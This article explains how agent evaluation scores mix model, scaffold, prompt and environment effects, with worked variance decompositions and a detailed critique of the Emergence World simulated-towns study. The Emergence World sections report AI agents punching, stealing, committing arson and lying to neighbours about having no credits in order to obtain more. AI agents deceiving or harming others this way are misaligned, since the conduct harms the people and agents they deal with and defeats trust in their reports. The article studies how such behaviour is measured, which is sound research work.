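# Separating Model Dispositions from Scaffold and Prompt Effects in Agent Evaluations

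## What a score for an AI agent measures

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop where it can call tools, see the results and act again. Given a bug report and access to a computer, an agent can read the code, change it, run the tests and try again if they fail. Developers and researchers compare agents by running them on fixed sets of tasks. Some sets measure capability, which is whether an agent can do something. Others measure propensity, which is how often an agent does something of its own accord under stated conditions. Behaviors measured this way include refusing a request, flattering a user (sycophancy) and resisting shutdown.

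A model on its own only turns text into text. A separate program, the scaffold (many engineers call it the harness), builds the model's input, offers it tools, handles errors and determines when to stop. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the scaffold and model working together. Two agents may therefore behave differently because of their models, their scaffolds, their instructions, the test environment, or some particular combination of these, though readers usually credit the resulting score to the model and, through it, to the company that trained it.

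### One bug fix, step by step

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) describes a coding scaffold in enough detail that a reader can follow a single repair through it. The paper's tasks come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python repositories. An agent solves a task if all the tests pass after its changes are applied.

The scaffold begins the run by giving the model a system prompt (standing instructions for the whole run), a description of the bug, an explanation of the available commands and, if the experimenters want one, a worked demonstration. The model then has to find the right file, and the scaffold limits what it can learn while searching. The search commands return at most 50 hits. When a query finds more, the scaffold returns only a suggestion to narrow the query.

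The file in the example, solvers/diophantine.py, is 3,093 lines long. The file viewer shows the model at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. A branch around line 404 handles equations of degree higher than three. The model writes that it needs a check "to ensure that all powers are the same", and outputs a command to replace lines 404 to 407. The scaffold applies the edit and, unlike a plain Linux shell, gives the model feedback on it. It runs a linter, a program that detects errors such as bad syntax. If the linter finds a serious enough error, the scaffold discards the edit, displays the error and prompts the model to try again. Otherwise it displays the changed lines.

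The scaffold also edits the record of the run. When a reply does not follow the required format, the scaffold sends back an error message until a valid reply arrives, then removes all but the first of those messages from the history. It also shortens each tool result older than the last five to one line. The scaffold can end a run early, too. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 of model use per task, and past that limit the scaffold submitted any existing edits, even if they were unfinished.

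The repository, the tests and the machine that holds the repository belong to the environment. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It assigns the scaffold six functions (processing observations, building context, controlling the loop, executing actions, updating memory, and enforcing permissions and budgets) and treats the environment and the criteria for success as separate from the scaffold. The environment also includes resource limits, and an agent that runs out of time fails however good its model is. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0 and saw fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

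Switching from a plain shell to SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's solve rate on 300 of the tasks from 11.0% to 18.0%. Yang and colleagues then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time. Showing the whole file instead of a 100-line window cut the rate to 12.7%, and keeping the full history cut it to 15.0%. With a search tool that displayed hits one at a time, the rate was 12.0%, lower than the 15.7% with no search tool, because the model tended to page through every hit until it had used up its budget or its context window (the most text it can take in at once). GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but the practice of naming both model and scaffold continues. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, for example, reports performance for each combination of the two.

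Newer scaffolds run the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Once the conversation passes a size limit, Codex replaces the long history with a shorter stand-in. A turn ends when the model sends the user a message without requesting another tool. Codex ships with instructions specific to each model, so a tester who swaps the model may well be swapping the prompt too, unless they supply their own instructions file. A test therefore measures a configuration, meaning one exact combination of model version, scaffold, prompt, tools and environment.

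### The score as a sum

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, write a score as an overall average plus contributions from the model, the scaffold, the pairing of the two, and the particular run. With separate terms for the prompt and the environment, the same idea reads:

Y = μ + model + scaffold + prompt + environment + interactions + ε

Here Y is the score of one run, μ is the mean of all scores in the experiment, and ε is run-to-run noise, the difference between a run's score and the average score for the same configuration. The model term is a main effect, the change in score from changing the model, averaged over the scaffolds, prompts and environments in the experiment. An interaction is the part of a score that depends on a combination, as when a scaffold helps one model and hurts another. To estimate main effects and interactions separately,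 an experimenter needs a crossed (or factorial) design, which runs combinations of models and scaffolds instead of giving each model one setup of its own.

Each term in the equation is a deviation from an average, so the equation fits any complete grid of scores exactly, and a model's "effect" can change when someone adds another scaffold to the grid.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and DeepSWE, which is Qwen3-32B with further training for agentic coding. They used two scaffolds. One, nano-agent, is a minimal program they wrote themselves. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE's developers had used it in training. Each figure in the table is the average share of 500 coding tasks solved over ten runs, with the temperature (the setting for how randomly a model picks its next piece of text)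 at zero.

| Scaffold | DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-agent | 20.4% | 16.4% | +4.0 points |
| R2E-Gym | 19.2% | 22.3% | −3.1 points |
| Average of the two | 19.8% | 19.35% | +0.45 points |

Which model scores higher depends on the scaffold. The main effect of the model, 0.45 points, is far from the lead in either scaffold. The interaction is the difference between the two leads, 4.0 − (−3.1) = 7.1 points. Run-to-run noise is unlikely to explain it, since its standard error, estimated from the spread among the ten runs in each cell, is about 0.9 points. Oddly, DeepSWE loses in R2E-Gym, the scaffold it trained in. At the temperatures the models' developers suggest, however, it leads there by 34.4% to 23.9%.

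Other reversals deserve less trust. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.4 led GLM-5.1 by 55.0% to 52.5% in a minimal scaffold but trailed it by 63.5% to 65.5% in a fuller one. Each figure comes from two runs of 100 tasks. If the runs varied about as much per task as those of Bjarnason and colleagues, the 4.5-point change in the gap between the models would have a standard error of roughly 4.5 points. Across ten identical runs, Bjarnason and colleagues found a difference of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and the worst, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero did not help, because small numerical differences in the software that runs the model still make runs diverge, often within the first few percent of the text.

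A factor can also change scores substantially without changing the ranking much. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found and repaired defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The defects therefore made little difference to choosing between agents, but a large difference to estimating what share of such tasks an agent can do.

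To compare the sources overall, researchers square each term and add up the squares across the grid. Each source's share of the total variation is its variance component. In the four cells of the table above, the interaction accounts for about 69% of the variation, the scaffold for 30% and the model for 1%. Wang and colleagues tested five models with five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks and found that the scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variation. These shares depend on which models and scaffolds are tested. The model's share will be small if the models are closely matched, as will the scaffold's if the scaffolds are nearly identical.

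### Dispositions that vary with the situation

Whether large interactions undermine claims about what a model is like depends on what a disposition is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, to call something soluble is roughly to say that it would dissolve if somebody put it in water. The encyclopedia also says that a thing can have a disposition it never displays. Dispositions come in degrees, and one disposition can have several triggers, as irascibility does in Metaphysics of Entanglement's *Potentiality Ch2 handout*, which summarizes the philosopher Barbara Vetter's view. Something else can also mask a disposition. Arsenic is still poisonous when someone who swallows it also takes the antidote. Similarly, a system prompt that forbids threats might reduce an agent's threats to zero without changing its tendency to make them.

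A disposition in a language model is a stable pattern in how the model responds to conditions. It may be a general tendency or a regular set of "if this, then that" responses. Calling a pattern a disposition doesn't imply that the model has feelings or intentions.

Psychologists argued over the same problem in people. For much of the twentieth century, they looked for traits by checking, for example, whether the people who behaved most conscientiously in one situation also did so in another. The correlations were low, though not zero. Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* set off the person–situation debate over whether character or circumstances better explain what people do. One defence of traits was to average each person's behaviour over many situations, since averages are far more stable than single observations. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*,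 Mischel and Shoda (1995) accepted that such averages are useful but objected to treating all the variation around them as error. They drew a comparison with meteorology, where San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles, but a forecaster who knew only that would give up on explaining the weather.

Their main evidence came from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers followed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded behaviour in five kinds of situation, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult. The researchers subtracted what was normal for each situation, split the observations into two separate samples, and tested whether the shape of a child's profile across situations in one sample matched its shape in the other. In the score equation, the subtraction removes the main effect of the situation, and correlating the shapes removes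 the main effect of the child because it ignores overall level. Only interaction and noise remain, and if there were only noise, the correlations would average zero.

They averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly, helpful talk. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive in response to friendly approaches. Averaging each child's behaviour across situations would hide most of what is distinctive about either of them. The figure of .19 is weak, so the argument holds much better for some behaviours than for others. Still, it establishes that disposition and interaction are compatible, so a model whose behaviour depends on the prompt or the scaffold may still have a disposition if that dependence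 repeats.

Nobody can assume that language models show this repetition. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) notes that many moral benchmarks assume stable values in the models they test. It borrows its design from experiments on people in which, for instance, the smell of cinnamon rolls made helpful behaviour more likely. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examines dozens of models with both questionnaires and behavioural tasks, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The analogy with the camp is also imperfect, because a child is one individual and a model may not be. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have not settled whether a model is more like an individual or a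 population. Some studies use prompts to draw many personas out of the same model.

### Four claims of increasing strength

A sentence such as "model A is more aggressive than model B" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

1. This configuration behaved in this way.
2. This model behaves in this way on average, over a stated range of configurations.
3. This model has a stable conditional pattern that predicts its behaviour in new configurations.
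4. The developer's choices caused the behaviour.

Claim 1 needs a full description of the configuration and enough trials (separate attempts at the same task) to rule out a lucky or unlucky run. It also needs a sound grader, the program or person that scores the result. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that announces a flight booking has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database. One well-supported claim of this kind is that DeepSWE solved 34.4% of the tasks in R2E-Gym at its usual temperature, averaged over ten runs.

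Claim 2 needs a crossed design, and it has to state the range it covers. Averaged over nano-agent and R2E-Gym at temperature zero, DeepSWE and Qwen3-32B score within half a point of each other, but that average doesn't help someone choose a model for just one of those scaffolds.

The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates how well the differences between models' average scores would hold up under other conditions drawn from the same range. It runs from 0 to 1 and is, roughly, the variation between models divided by the sum of that variation and the interaction and noise that remain after averaging. If the differences between models stay about the same from one scaffold to the next, G is close to 1. For the two models in the table it would be close to 0, since their average difference is tiny and a change of scaffold reverses it. A high G applies only to conditions like those in the sample,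 so a high G from ten similar coding scaffolds is little evidence of how the models would compare on an eleventh that works differently.

For claim 3, a tester has to predict the behaviour in configurations that were not used to find the pattern, and then run them. The camp study, however, showed only that the children's profiles repeated across new samples of the same five situations. To go further, Mischel and Shoda proposed describing situations by their psychological features ("an adult warns the child") rather than their names ("the dining hall"), because features recur in new places. For an agent, "in R2E-Gym" names a situation, while "when the scaffold has cut the early history" describes a feature, so a pattern stated in terms of that feature could be tested in a scaffold that nobody has tried yet.

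Comparing a trait between models also assumes that the test measures the same thing in each model. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues use the statistician William Meredith's definition, under which invariance holds if test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. They doubt that it holds even between language models. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training in law can raise a model's average much more than extra training in chemistry, and it would be strange to conclude that the model trained in law had become more intelligent in general. A single question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if groups matched on the trait pass it at different rates. Researchers often look for DIF with item response theory (IRT),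 a family of models that use a test-taker's trait level and a question's difficulty and discrimination (how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers) to predict whether the test-taker will pass the question.

Claim 4, developer attribution, is about causes. A difference between two companies' models does not establish it, because the models differ in size, data, training and age all at once. DeepSWE is Qwen3-32B with further training, so comparing the two is unusually close to a proper experiment. The further training very probably caused the gaps between them, but it raised the score in one scaffold and lowered it in the other at temperature zero, and the comparison does not show which part of the training was responsible. Developers also influence behavior in ways other than training. If a habit of an OpenAI model comes from the instructions that ship with Codex, OpenAI's choices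 did cause it, but the same model may not have it in another scaffold.

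## Emergence World and the claim that some models are violent

In May 2026 Emergence AI, a New York company that develops autonomous AI systems for businesses, published an experiment in which groups of ten agents lived in separate virtual towns for 15 days. In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, Gemini 3 Flash from Google, or GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. In a fifth town, the agents ran on a mix of the four models. The agents in the Claude town committed no crimes, and those in the Gemini town committed 683. Many readers concluded that some companies' models are violent and others are not.

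The experiment controls more variables than most agent comparisons do, because every town had the same roles, rules and tools. That makes it useful for examining what a researcher still can't conclude after changing only the model.

### How the towns worked

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town with more than 40 places and more than 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places. For example, an agent has to be in the town hall to vote. Every town had the same ten characters, each with a fixed role. Flora was the resource strategist, Mira the behavior analyst and Kade the risk researcher.

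Each agent started with 3 credits, which it could spend to recharge its energy. Energy fell constantly, and an agent died if it ran out. Agents could steal credits or earn them by pitching their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. They could also change the town's constitution or remove one another with 70% of the votes.

Akkil and colleagues counted a crime each time an agent punched another, stole credits or set fire to a building. They measured deception separately, by checking what agents said against the town's records. In the table, the crime counts for the single-model towns come from Emergence AI's blog post *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the rates and deception figures come from the paper.

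| Town | Crimes | Crimes per 100 actions | Agents alive at the end | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0.0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini | 683 | 5.3 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok | 183 | 4.6 | 0 (all died within 4 days) | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4 | 0 (all died within 7 days) | 0 |
| Mixed | 237 or 352 | – | 3 | 12 |

The paper reports 237 crimes for the mixed town, while the blog post reports 352. The readme in the project's code repository, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, includes intimidation in the crime indicator, which might explain the difference.

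Total crimes are a poor way to compare these towns because some lasted much longer than others. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, and the Gemini total is larger because its agents survived longer. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but they did little of anything, including what they needed to do to stay alive, so their low count may reflect inactivity rather than restraint.

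### From five towns to four companies

Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called Claude "the safest" in the Fortune headline and referred to GPT-5-mini as ChatGPT in the article. Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* speculated about what would happen "if Elon Musk's bot ruled the world". Riethmüller, in *Research simulation* on the German technology site heise, joked that the Grok town would appeal to its "founding father". A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026), concluded that each town's fate closely matched how the developer had trained the model. Coverage continued for months, and in November Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, took the crimes as a sign that commercial models might also break other restrictions, such as those on pornographic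 material.

Emergence AI's publications are inconsistent about whether the models caused the differences in crime between towns. When Akkil and colleagues define the crime measure, they say that frequent crime in one town, under the same rules as the others, is evidence that a tendency to coercion is "attributable to the model" and not to the environment. But in their limitations section, they disclaim any statistical ranking of the models and ask readers to treat the observations as illustrations, not causal claims. The company's blog post has a similar disclaimer, but just before it the company suggests that agents optimized for creativity may be "structurally predisposed to behavioral instability", which is a causal claim about models like Gemini.

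The disclaimers are right, but the definition is wrong. If two towns have the same rules and different amounts of crime, the rules alone cannot explain the difference. But the models may have reacted differently to those particular rules, and other rules might have ranked the models differently. When every town has the same environment, the data show only the sum of the model's main effect and its interaction with that environment, so the two cannot be separated. Similarly, testing only in nano-agent would have hidden DeepSWE's loss in R2E-Gym.

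The wording of the prompt gives reasons to suspect an interaction between model and prompt. Each agent has a need called Influence, which it can restore by writing good blog posts, getting proposals accepted, or asserting "social dominance through physical interactions". The first two examples of such interactions are punching and intimidating, though the next sentence states that physical violence is criminal. The prompt also penalizes passive observation, and the description of the arson tool reserves it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads a little like a stage direction. Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools deliberately, to create moral dilemmas. A model that punches someone under these instructions may be ranking an incentive above a prohibition, or playing a part in what looks like a drama. Results from five towns that all used the same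 prompt can't show whether the model would punch anyone if the prompt offered no influence for it.

Each agent's prompt also names the model it runs on. Grok has a public reputation for having few restrictions, and its training data may reflect that reputation, so seeing the name might affect how Grok acts. Rerunning the Grok town with another model's name in the prompt would be an easy way to check this.

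### Why a town counts as one observation

The ten agents in each town influence one another, so their hundreds of crimes are a smaller sample than the same number of independent acts would be. Akkil told the magazine Shaastra that an agent who receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way (Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026)). In the log of the Grok town's first day, Blackbox punched Anchor at 18:25, and Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later Flora threatened Anchor and then stole Anchor's credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. If Blackbox had gone somewhere else that evening, several of these acts might never have happened.

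The unit of replication is whatever an experimenter has to repeat to learn how much the results vary by chance. Here it is the town. Let T be the variance between towns that run the same model, and A the variance between agents within a town. With k towns of n agents each, the variance of a model's average is

T/k + A/(kn)

Adding agents to a town shrinks only the second term. With a single town, T stays at its full size and cannot be estimated from the data.

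With one town per model, one of the two always has more crime, so the order alone is not evidence that the models differ. A few repetitions make the order informative. With four towns per model, there are 70 ways to divide the eight towns between the models, and only two of them give one model all four of the most violent towns. If the model made no difference, that would happen about 3% of the time.

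Emergence AI ran each configuration several times. Akkil and colleagues write that the numbers varied from run to run but the general character of each town did not. They say they show one representative run per condition. If this is accurate, it matters a lot.

If every Claude town was orderly and every Grok town collapsed, swapping the model very probably changes what happens in this environment. But the paper does not report the number of runs, the spread of the crime counts, or how the researchers chose the representative runs. Other Gemini towns might have ended with 600 crimes or with 200. The researchers also assigned labels such as "collapse" themselves, using a rubric they call intentionally coarse.

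Filling a whole town with one model creates a further problem, since a change of model changes an agent and all nine of its neighbors. Write r(a, b) for the crime rate of an agent that runs model a among neighbors that run model b. Then

r(Gemini, Gemini) − r(Claude, Claude) = [r(Gemini, Claude) − r(Claude, Claude)] + [r(Gemini, Gemini) − r(Gemini, Claude)]

The first bracket is the effect of putting one Gemini agent into a Claude town. The second is the effect of then giving that agent Gemini neighbors. The single-model towns give only the left-hand side, 5.3 points, which is consistent with almost any split between the brackets. For example, agents that rarely start a fight but always hit back could produce a very violent town.

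### What happened when the models lived together

Agents had neighbors running other models only in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues report the share of each agent's actions that broke the rules.

| Model | Own town | Mixed town | Individual agents in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | Flora 7.8%, Mira 3.1%, Anchor 0.6% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | Blackbox 1.4%, Anvil 0.2%, Genome 0% |
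| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | Horizon 2.0%, Spark 0.1% |
| Claude | 0.0% | 0.04% | Kade 0.07%, Lovely 0% |

In a town with only Grok agents, the agents broke the rules almost as often as Gemini agents did. In the mixed town, Grok agents broke them about as rarely as GPT-5-mini agents, so someone who had seen only that town would have had no reason to single out Grok.

Akkil and colleagues suggest that a "low-violation majority" restrained the Grok agents in the mixed town, yet they credit the two Claude agents there with staying constructive among a "high-violation majority". The first description fits better, since Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations. Even so, restraint by neighbors is only one possible reason for Grok's tenfold drop. The 4.6% rate covers all ten characters in the Grok town, while the 0.4% rate covers only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox in the mixed town, so a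 fair comparison would follow those three characters in both towns. The Grok town also ran a version without step-by-step reasoning, while the model list for the mixed town gives only "grok-4-1-fast". That is probably shorthand, but if the versions differed, the drop might have nothing to do with neighbors.

The case for bad influence is even weaker. The blog post describes Claude agents starting to intimidate and steal in the mixed town, but this was one agent in one dispute. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town and three in 4,122 in the mixed town. At the mixed-town rate, we would expect 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions, and would see none about a quarter of the time. Kade may also have been disposed to retaliate under severe provocation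 in both towns. Nobody in the Claude town burned down any houses, so we can't tell how Kade would have responded to that there.

Role and model are hard to separate because each role in the mixed town went to only one model. Flora, a Gemini agent, had instructions to use resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". Lovely, a Claude agent, was to be the city's "memory and conscience". It would be surprising if this had no effect. On the other hand, the description of Anchor's role recommends "physical confrontations", and Anchor, which also ran on Gemini, committed only three violations. (It was much less active than the other two. Its rate implies about 500 actions, against roughly 3,300 for Mira.)

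Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, citing the risk researcher, Kade, whose violation rate was 0.07% with Claude in the mixed town and 3.6% with Grok in the Grok town. The comparison shows that the role alone doesn't determine the violation rate. But Kade's neighbors changed along with the model, and in the Grok town they were punching and robbing each other from the first evening.

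Comparing agents within the mixed town gives better evidence, because they all faced the same events. The two Claude agents committed 3 violations in 8,168 actions, while the three Gemini agents committed 219 in about 5,200, more than 100 times the rate. Differences in role could explain some of that gap, but I doubt they explain all of it.

 

It is still a comparison of two agents with three, in a single town.

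Deaths also make the crime trend harder to interpret. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in the mixed town levelled off because of saturation or growing restraint, while the blog post links the plateau to the deaths of seven of the ten agents. Mira, the second most frequent offender, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026) places this episode in the mixed town.

### Deception puts the towns in a different order

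The Claude town did best on crime but worst on deception. In the typical lie, an agent told several neighbors that it had no credits and was about to shut down, and asked each of them for one, when the ledger showed that it still had credits. Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, search all 70,489 logged actions for possible deceptions, and then checked its flags against the town's records. The check was necessary because the model had flagged some truthful complaints about theft and arson as fabrications, and only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town were confirmed.

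Of the 29 lies flagged in the Claude town, 18 were verified, more than in any other town. The researchers set aside the other 11, in which agents had spread false claims as part of declared experiments on their neighbors. The count of 18 is less damning than it looks, because a lie told to five neighbors counts five times, and all 29 flags come from about six episodes. The Grok agents, who lived for only four days, also told verified lies at nearly the same daily rate (1.0, against 1.2 in the Claude town).

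The length of the study matters too. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude town until the tenth day, so a one-week experiment would have recorded no incidents there on either measure. The models' ranking on deception also changes when different models share a town. In the mixed town, the researchers confirmed no lies by the two Claude agents and attributed 10 of the 12 verified deceptions to Gemini agents.

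### Claims about companies

The study includes four models, each from a different company and none its developer's flagship. Akkil and colleagues chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions to save money, and they warn that flagship models might behave differently. The match by cost tier that they describe is rough, since Sonnet is in the middle of Anthropic's range, above the smaller Haiku. A headline about ChatGPT or "Elon Musk's bot" therefore covers many models that the study didn't test.

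Gizmodo pointed out that Emergence AI sells the kind of "formally verified safety architectures" that it recommends based on the results. In *Emergence World*, the Substack writer aigovernancelead praised the experiment as an advance in long-term testing but listed as limitations its engineered incentives, small scale and lack of an independent audit at the time.

A second season began on 29 June. In JDN's interview *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), the company's chief executive said that the season keeps the same characters and roles, adds models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and introduces unexpected shocks. The readme lists larger models for the new season, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 Reasoning. Including more models from more developers will help, but if the new Grok town turns out peaceful, the larger model, the added reasoning and the shocks will all be possible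 explanations, because they changed together.

### A design that could answer the question

A better experiment would start by adding the missing combinations of agent and neighbors. For Claude and Gemini, it would include the two single-model towns, towns with one Gemini agent among nine Claude agents, and towns with one Claude agent among nine Gemini agents. Comparing these four kinds of town would separate the effect of an agent's own model from the effect of its neighbors' model. The lone agent should take a different role in each repetition, so that its results don't depend on one role.

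Experiments with towns that mix models need to rotate the roles among the models. An experimenter could divide the ten roles into four blocks, assign one model to each block, and shift each model to the next block in each new town. After four towns, each model would have played each role once. Repeating the cycle would show how much towns differ by chance.

The rules have to vary as well. The most informative change is probably to delete the words that offer influence in return for punching, and a second version could leave out the model's name. Testing the four kinds of town with two prompts, and running each combination four times, takes 32 towns, which is expensive at 15 days each. Akkil and colleagues found that the towns had diverged within the first week, so shorter runs would capture most of the violence but might miss late developments such as the lies in the Claude town. The researchers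 should choose their measures in advance, count crimes per living agent per day, and publish every run. To make a claim about companies, they would also need several models from each developer.

If Gemini agents then committed more crimes than Claude agents regardless of their role, neighbors and prompt, it would be fair to call Gemini the more violent model. If the gap appeared only under the prompt that rewards punching, the finding would be narrower but perhaps more useful, since whoever deploys the model can change the prompt.

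## The same models run in several scaffolds

Emergence World tested every model under a single set of rules. Other researchers have published crossed experiments, in which each model runs in several scaffolds. One is small enough to work through by hand.

### A decomposition by hand

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. In this benchmark, the agent handles customer service for a shop, talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The researchers gave each combination of model and scaffold one attempt at each of the same 15 retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the customer throughout and was also one of the models tested.

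Two of the scaffolds are enough to show the method. With tool-calling, the model requests tools through the interface its developer built for tool use. With ReAct, it writes its reasoning and then an action as ordinary text. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 (11) | 0.667 (10) | 0.667 (10) | 0.689 |
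| ReAct | 0.533 (8) | 0.467 (7) | 0.400 (6) | 0.467 |
| Average | 0.633 | 0.567 | 0.533 | 0.578 |

The grand mean is 0.578. A scaffold's effect is its row average minus the grand mean, which gives +0.111 for tool-calling and −0.111 for ReAct. A model's effect is its column average minus the grand mean, which gives +0.056 for Sonnet, −0.011 for Haiku and −0.044 for GPT-4o.

The interaction is the difference between the actual score and the score predicted from these effects. For GPT-4o with tool-calling, the prediction is 0.578 + 0.111 − 0.044, or 0.644 from unrounded figures. The actual score was 0.667, so the interaction is +0.022, and for GPT-4o with ReAct it is −0.022. For Sonnet and Haiku it is −0.011 with tool-calling and +0.011 with ReAct. When the effects are squared and summed over the six cells, the scaffold accounts for 86% of the variation between cells, the model for 12% and the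 interaction for 2%.

One task is worth 1/15, or 0.067, three times the largest interaction. Sonnet and Haiku each solved three fewer tasks with ReAct than with tool-calling, and GPT-4o solved four fewer. If GPT-4o had solved one more task with ReAct, every interaction in the grid would be exactly zero.

Chance can easily produce a difference of one task. When Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet with tool-calling under identical conditions, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. Two flipped results between two runs suggest a standard deviation of about one task per cell. Comparing GPT-4o's drop with Sonnet's involves four cells, so the standard error is about √4 = 2 tasks, twice the observed difference. Reducing the standard error to half that difference would take 16 times as many attempts, or 240 per cell. A single rerun gives only a rough estimate of the noise, but the noise would have to be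 far lower to change the conclusion.

The evidence for a scaffold effect is stronger. All three models did worse with ReAct, together solving 21 of 45 tasks, compared with 31 with tool-calling. Calculated the same way, the standard error of that ten-task drop is about 2.4 tasks. That standard error applies only to these 15 tasks, though, and the evidence about other retail tasks is weaker. GPT-4o solved six tasks only with tool-calling and two only with ReAct, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time.

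The full table adds a few-shot scaffold, which includes worked examples (0.733 for Sonnet, 0.533 for Haiku, 0.600 for GPT-4o), and one called act (0.667, 0.600 and 0.667). GPT-4o ties with Sonnet under act and comes last under ReAct, so the ranking seems to depend on the scaffold. The interaction's share of the variation rises to 11%, but noise as large as in the rerun would on average produce an interaction about twice as large.

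For the same 12 cells, Zhang and colleagues attribute 2.9% of the variation to the scaffold and 0.8% to the model, while the method above gives 70% and 19%. Their percentages are smaller because their total includes the variation between individual attempts, most of which comes from some tasks being harder than others. The ratio of the scaffold's share to the model's is the same either way. Percentages from two studies are comparable only if both studies divide by the same kind of total.

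If each pairing of model and scaffold is run only once, the grid's results alone can't distinguish an interaction from noise. Wang and colleagues ran each of their 25 pairings three times on the medical tasks. They attribute 58% of the variation to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to the interaction and 18% to differences between repeated runs. Even with three runs per pairing, noise alone would produce an apparent interaction of around 6% in a grid of that size, so the real interaction is perhaps half the reported 12%.

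### A larger grid on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. GAIA questions have short, checkable answers, but finding them takes web browsing, file reading and several steps of work. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts per question for each model in each scaffold, for a total of 6,255 planned attempts.

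The first scaffold is ReAct. In the second, planner–actor–rater, the same model alternates between planning, acting and judging whether the answer is good enough. In the third, the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table shows accuracy on Level 2.

| Model | ReAct | Planner–actor–rater | Plan, then execute | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
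| Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% | 26 points (20) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points (10) |
| Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points (14) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points |

A fault involving Anthropic's API ended 314 attempts across the two levels, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. The table excludes these attempts, except in the bracketed gaps, which count them as wrong answers. The fault occurred when the software had removed earlier web addresses from a long history, so it probably affected hard questions more often than easy ones. Opus's real gap is therefore likely between 14 and 28 points.

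Starace tested for an interaction with a mixed-effects logistic regression that predicts the odds of a correct answer from the scaffold, the model and the level, and gives each question its own difficulty. Starace fitted it with and without the eight terms that let a scaffold's effect differ between models. If a scaffold's effect didn't differ between models, adding those terms would improve the fit by about 8 on average on the chi-squared scale. The improvement was 83 with the failed attempts counted as wrong and 122 with them excluded. The regression inflates both figures because it treats repeated attempts at a question as more independent than they probably are, but both are far above 8.

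Part of this interaction may come from the tools. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool that used the model developer's own search service where one was available. All three Claude models did much better with planner–actor–rater than with ReAct, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 showed no clear gain. The difference could equally reflect a trait the Claude models share or the quality of Anthropic's search.

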